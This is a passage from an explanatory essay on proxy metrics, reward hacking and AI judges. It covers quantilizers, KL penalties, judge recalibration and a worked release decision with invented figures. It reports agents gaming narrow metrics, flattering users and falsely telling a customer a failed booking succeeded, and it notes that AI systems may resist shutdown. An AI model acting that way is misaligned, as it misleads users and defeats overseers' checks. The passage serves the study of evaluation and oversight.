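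### Several metrics, or simpler ones

Adding metrics reduces the number of qualities that a system can sacrifice. In the recommendation example, fully optimising a proxy that covers one of the four qualities leaves G at 10. Covering two raises that to 14.1, covering three to 17.3 and covering all four to 20. Even with three, G ends below its starting value of 18.8.

Manheim makes the same point about schools. If reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's score, then science, art and physical education count for nothing, so even a rough measure of those subjects can help. But extra metrics add little if the same trick defeats them all, as when pupils cheat in every exam. It is also safer to set a separate minimum for each metric than to combine them into a single total, which lets easy points make up for a serious failure, as happened with the medical rubrics.

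Manheim also recommends using a metric as a standard to reach instead of a quantity to maximise. A salesperson with a fixed target has less reason to mislead customers once they have met it. But fixed limits can backfire. When a regulation capped the hours flight crews could work, airlines tried to schedule them as close to the cap as possible.

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work. He blames the recent security breaches on training models relentlessly for user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. He also suspects that retraining a whole language model for each new task distorts its behaviour elsewhere, but admits that nobody can know this for sure.

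The theory supports restricting what a system can do more clearly than it supports simplifying the metric. Restrictions remove policies that the system could use to hack the proxy. A simpler metric makes loopholes easier to find, but it usually omits more of what people value. Skalse and colleagues warn that a reward for a narrow task will not protect people's broader values if the system's actions are unrestricted. A simple metric is therefore most suitable for a system whose powers are limited to the task the metric measures.

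### Early stopping and KL penalties

Optimizing a proxy often improves the goal before harming it, as happened in the experiments with reward models, so a developer can stop when the goal peaks. The peak is hard to see because the proxy keeps rising afterwards. Neth points out that early stopping requires less information than measuring the goal, since people only need to know whether things are getting better or worse. But harm may be delayed or have some other cause, and an AI system may resist being switched off.

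A KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its original behaviour, works without anyone monitoring the goal, but it offers less protection than it seems to. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, so it did little more than early stopping would have done. If the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, a model can also exploit them while staying very close to its original behaviour.

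Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy as conditions change. In the recommendation example, the designers would also start rewarding diversity and well-being once these had fallen to the level of the other two qualities. If the system wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between updates, each step brings it closer to the goal. Holding the omitted qualities fixed during each step allows the process to reach the best possible state. Neth replies that both methods demand a lot of measurement, because designers would have to know how much each quality matters at every stage. If they could measure that, they would hardly need a proxy.

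### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a system that optimises only to a fixed degree. It starts with a base distribution, such as the actions that human workers would typically take. It ranks those actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top share q. With q = 1%, each action in the top group becomes 100 times as likely as before, and no action gains more than that. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

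average cost ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the base distribution.

If one human action in 100,000 would cause a disaster, then at most one in 1,000 actions chosen by a quantilizer with q = 1% would cause one. This bound holds even if the proxy gives disastrous actions very high scores, and nobody has to know in advance which actions those are. Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, with n in place of 1/q.

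This guarantee is stronger than a KL penalty's, which limits only an average. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a model made some outputs a million times as likely at a KL divergence of 0.014. A quantilizer with q = 1% could not make any output more than 100 times as likely.

The bound offers little protection if the base distribution is itself risky. If people cause a disaster once in 200 actions, the same quantilizer might cause one in half of its actions. Using the bound also requires an estimate of that base rate, which is hard to get for rare events. If harm depends on a series of ten choices and the system quantilizes each one separately, a harmful sequence can become up to 100^10 times as likely. A system that imitates ordinary actions also gives up unusual ones that might have been much better.

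### AI judges that give too much credit

Developers often have a language model judge an agent's work, because checking the real outcome is slow or would interfere with a live system. These judges tend to credit work that reads well but failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well judges recognise false success, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best judge on one benchmark scored 0.64, and giving it the full task specification didn't help. Judges treated a long, complicated series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished, even if those actions had changed nothing.

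Checking each step can reveal errors that don't affect the final reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted errors in correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply could not detect four kinds of error that left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these errors, but it flagged the correct versions just as often. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every run with these errors and none of 100 correct runs.

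Another remedy is to base the judge's instructions on known outcomes. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) started with a general rubric and applied it to customer-service runs for which a database showed whether the agent had succeeded. They gave a language model the cases the judge had got wrong, with the true outcomes, and had it revise the rubric. They kept revisions that matched the outcomes at least as well on separate runs. In one test case, a booking tool reported that the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The original rubric passed this run and the revised one failed it.

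Of 52 failed customer-service runs, the judge passed nine with the original rubric and six with the revised one, a third fewer, although the abstract describes this as roughly half as often. The difference is only three runs, and if each had been equally likely to favour either rubric, all three would have favoured the revised one an eighth of the time. On a shopping benchmark, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. With either rubric, the judge also passed only two of the ten successful customer-service runs, so six of the eight runs it passed with the revised rubric were failures. A stronger judge than this 7-billion-parameter model might benefit more, but these results would not justify relying on the judge for a release decision.

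### Regular recalibration

A team that has checked some outcomes can correct a judge's pass rate instead of trying to perfect the judge. Suppose that it passes a share a of good runs and a share b of bad ones, and that its overall pass rate is P. The true share of good runs is then

(P − b) / (a − b).

With P = 90%, a = 98% and b = 40%, the true share is 86%. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for errors in screening tests, and *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that developers should apply it to the quality figures they report.

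The correction gives a wrong answer if the judge's error rates change. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that developers cannot in general carry these rates over from one agent to another. If a new agent writes more convincing accounts of its failures, b might rise to 60%, and the same 90% pass rate would mean only 79% of runs were good. The paper recommends auditing a random sample for each agent. The formula also becomes very unstable when a and b are close together, as they were for the judge that Quinn and colleagues tested.

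### An expert veto

A veto lets someone stop a release even when all the scores look good. It is useful if experts notice faults that the metrics miss, as OpenAI's testers did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, though one case doesn't show how reliable such warnings are.

People can game human judgement too. Manheim notes that ratings from fellow programmers discourage fast, careless work but also reward flattery and looking busy. Choosing the criteria after seeing the results can look arbitrary or hide favouritism. If each veto pauses the release for an investigation, the team can record the findings and learn how much weight the experts' warnings deserve.

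### A release decision with 200 expert hours

Suppose a company wants to replace the AI agent that answers its customers. The company's only metric is the pass rate from an AI judge, which is 88% for the old version and 92% for the new one. The company also has 200 hours of expert time, and reviewing a conversation properly takes half an hour. The team spends the hours as follows.

| Hours | Work | Purpose |
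|---|---|---|
| 10 | List what the score omits and how an agent could raise it without helping customers | Decide what to look for and fix the release rule in advance |
| 120 | Review both versions' answers to 120 random requests, without knowing the version or the judge's verdict | Compare the versions and recalibrate the judge |
| 50 | Review 100 conversations about refunds and account changes | Search for rare but serious failures |
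| 20 | Keep in reserve | Investigate any expert's objection |

The team agrees to release the new version only if the random sample rules out a fall of more than 3 percentage points in the share of good answers, and no expert's objection remains unresolved. The invented results for the random sample are:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge passed | 106 of 120 (88%) | 110 of 120 (92%) |
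| Answers the experts considered good | 97 of 120 (81%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| Bad answers the judge passed | 11 of 23 (48%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |

The experts find the new version 5.8 points worse. If the old version alone did well on 19 requests and the new version alone did well on 12, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 points worse to 3 points better. The new version might still be slightly better, but it does not meet the release rule, and the 4-point gain in the judge's scores lies outside the interval.

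The bottom row shows that the judge passes more of the new version's bad answers, perhaps because they sound more confident. This may explain why the score was misleading. Correcting the new score with the judge's error rates on the old version would have given an estimate of 87% good answers, but the experts found 75%. The team should keep the old version and use the reserved hours to find out why the judge passes these bad answers.

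If the new version had met the rule, the team would still know little about rare failures. Even with no serious failures in the 120 random answers, up to 2.5% of all answers might contain one. A sensible next step would be to give the new version to a small share of customers, count how many have to contact the company again about the same problem, and switch back if that number rises. This would be reasonable for mistakes the company can fix, such as a delayed refund. If one bad answer could do serious and permanent harm, 200 hours of review would not be enough to justify even a small release.
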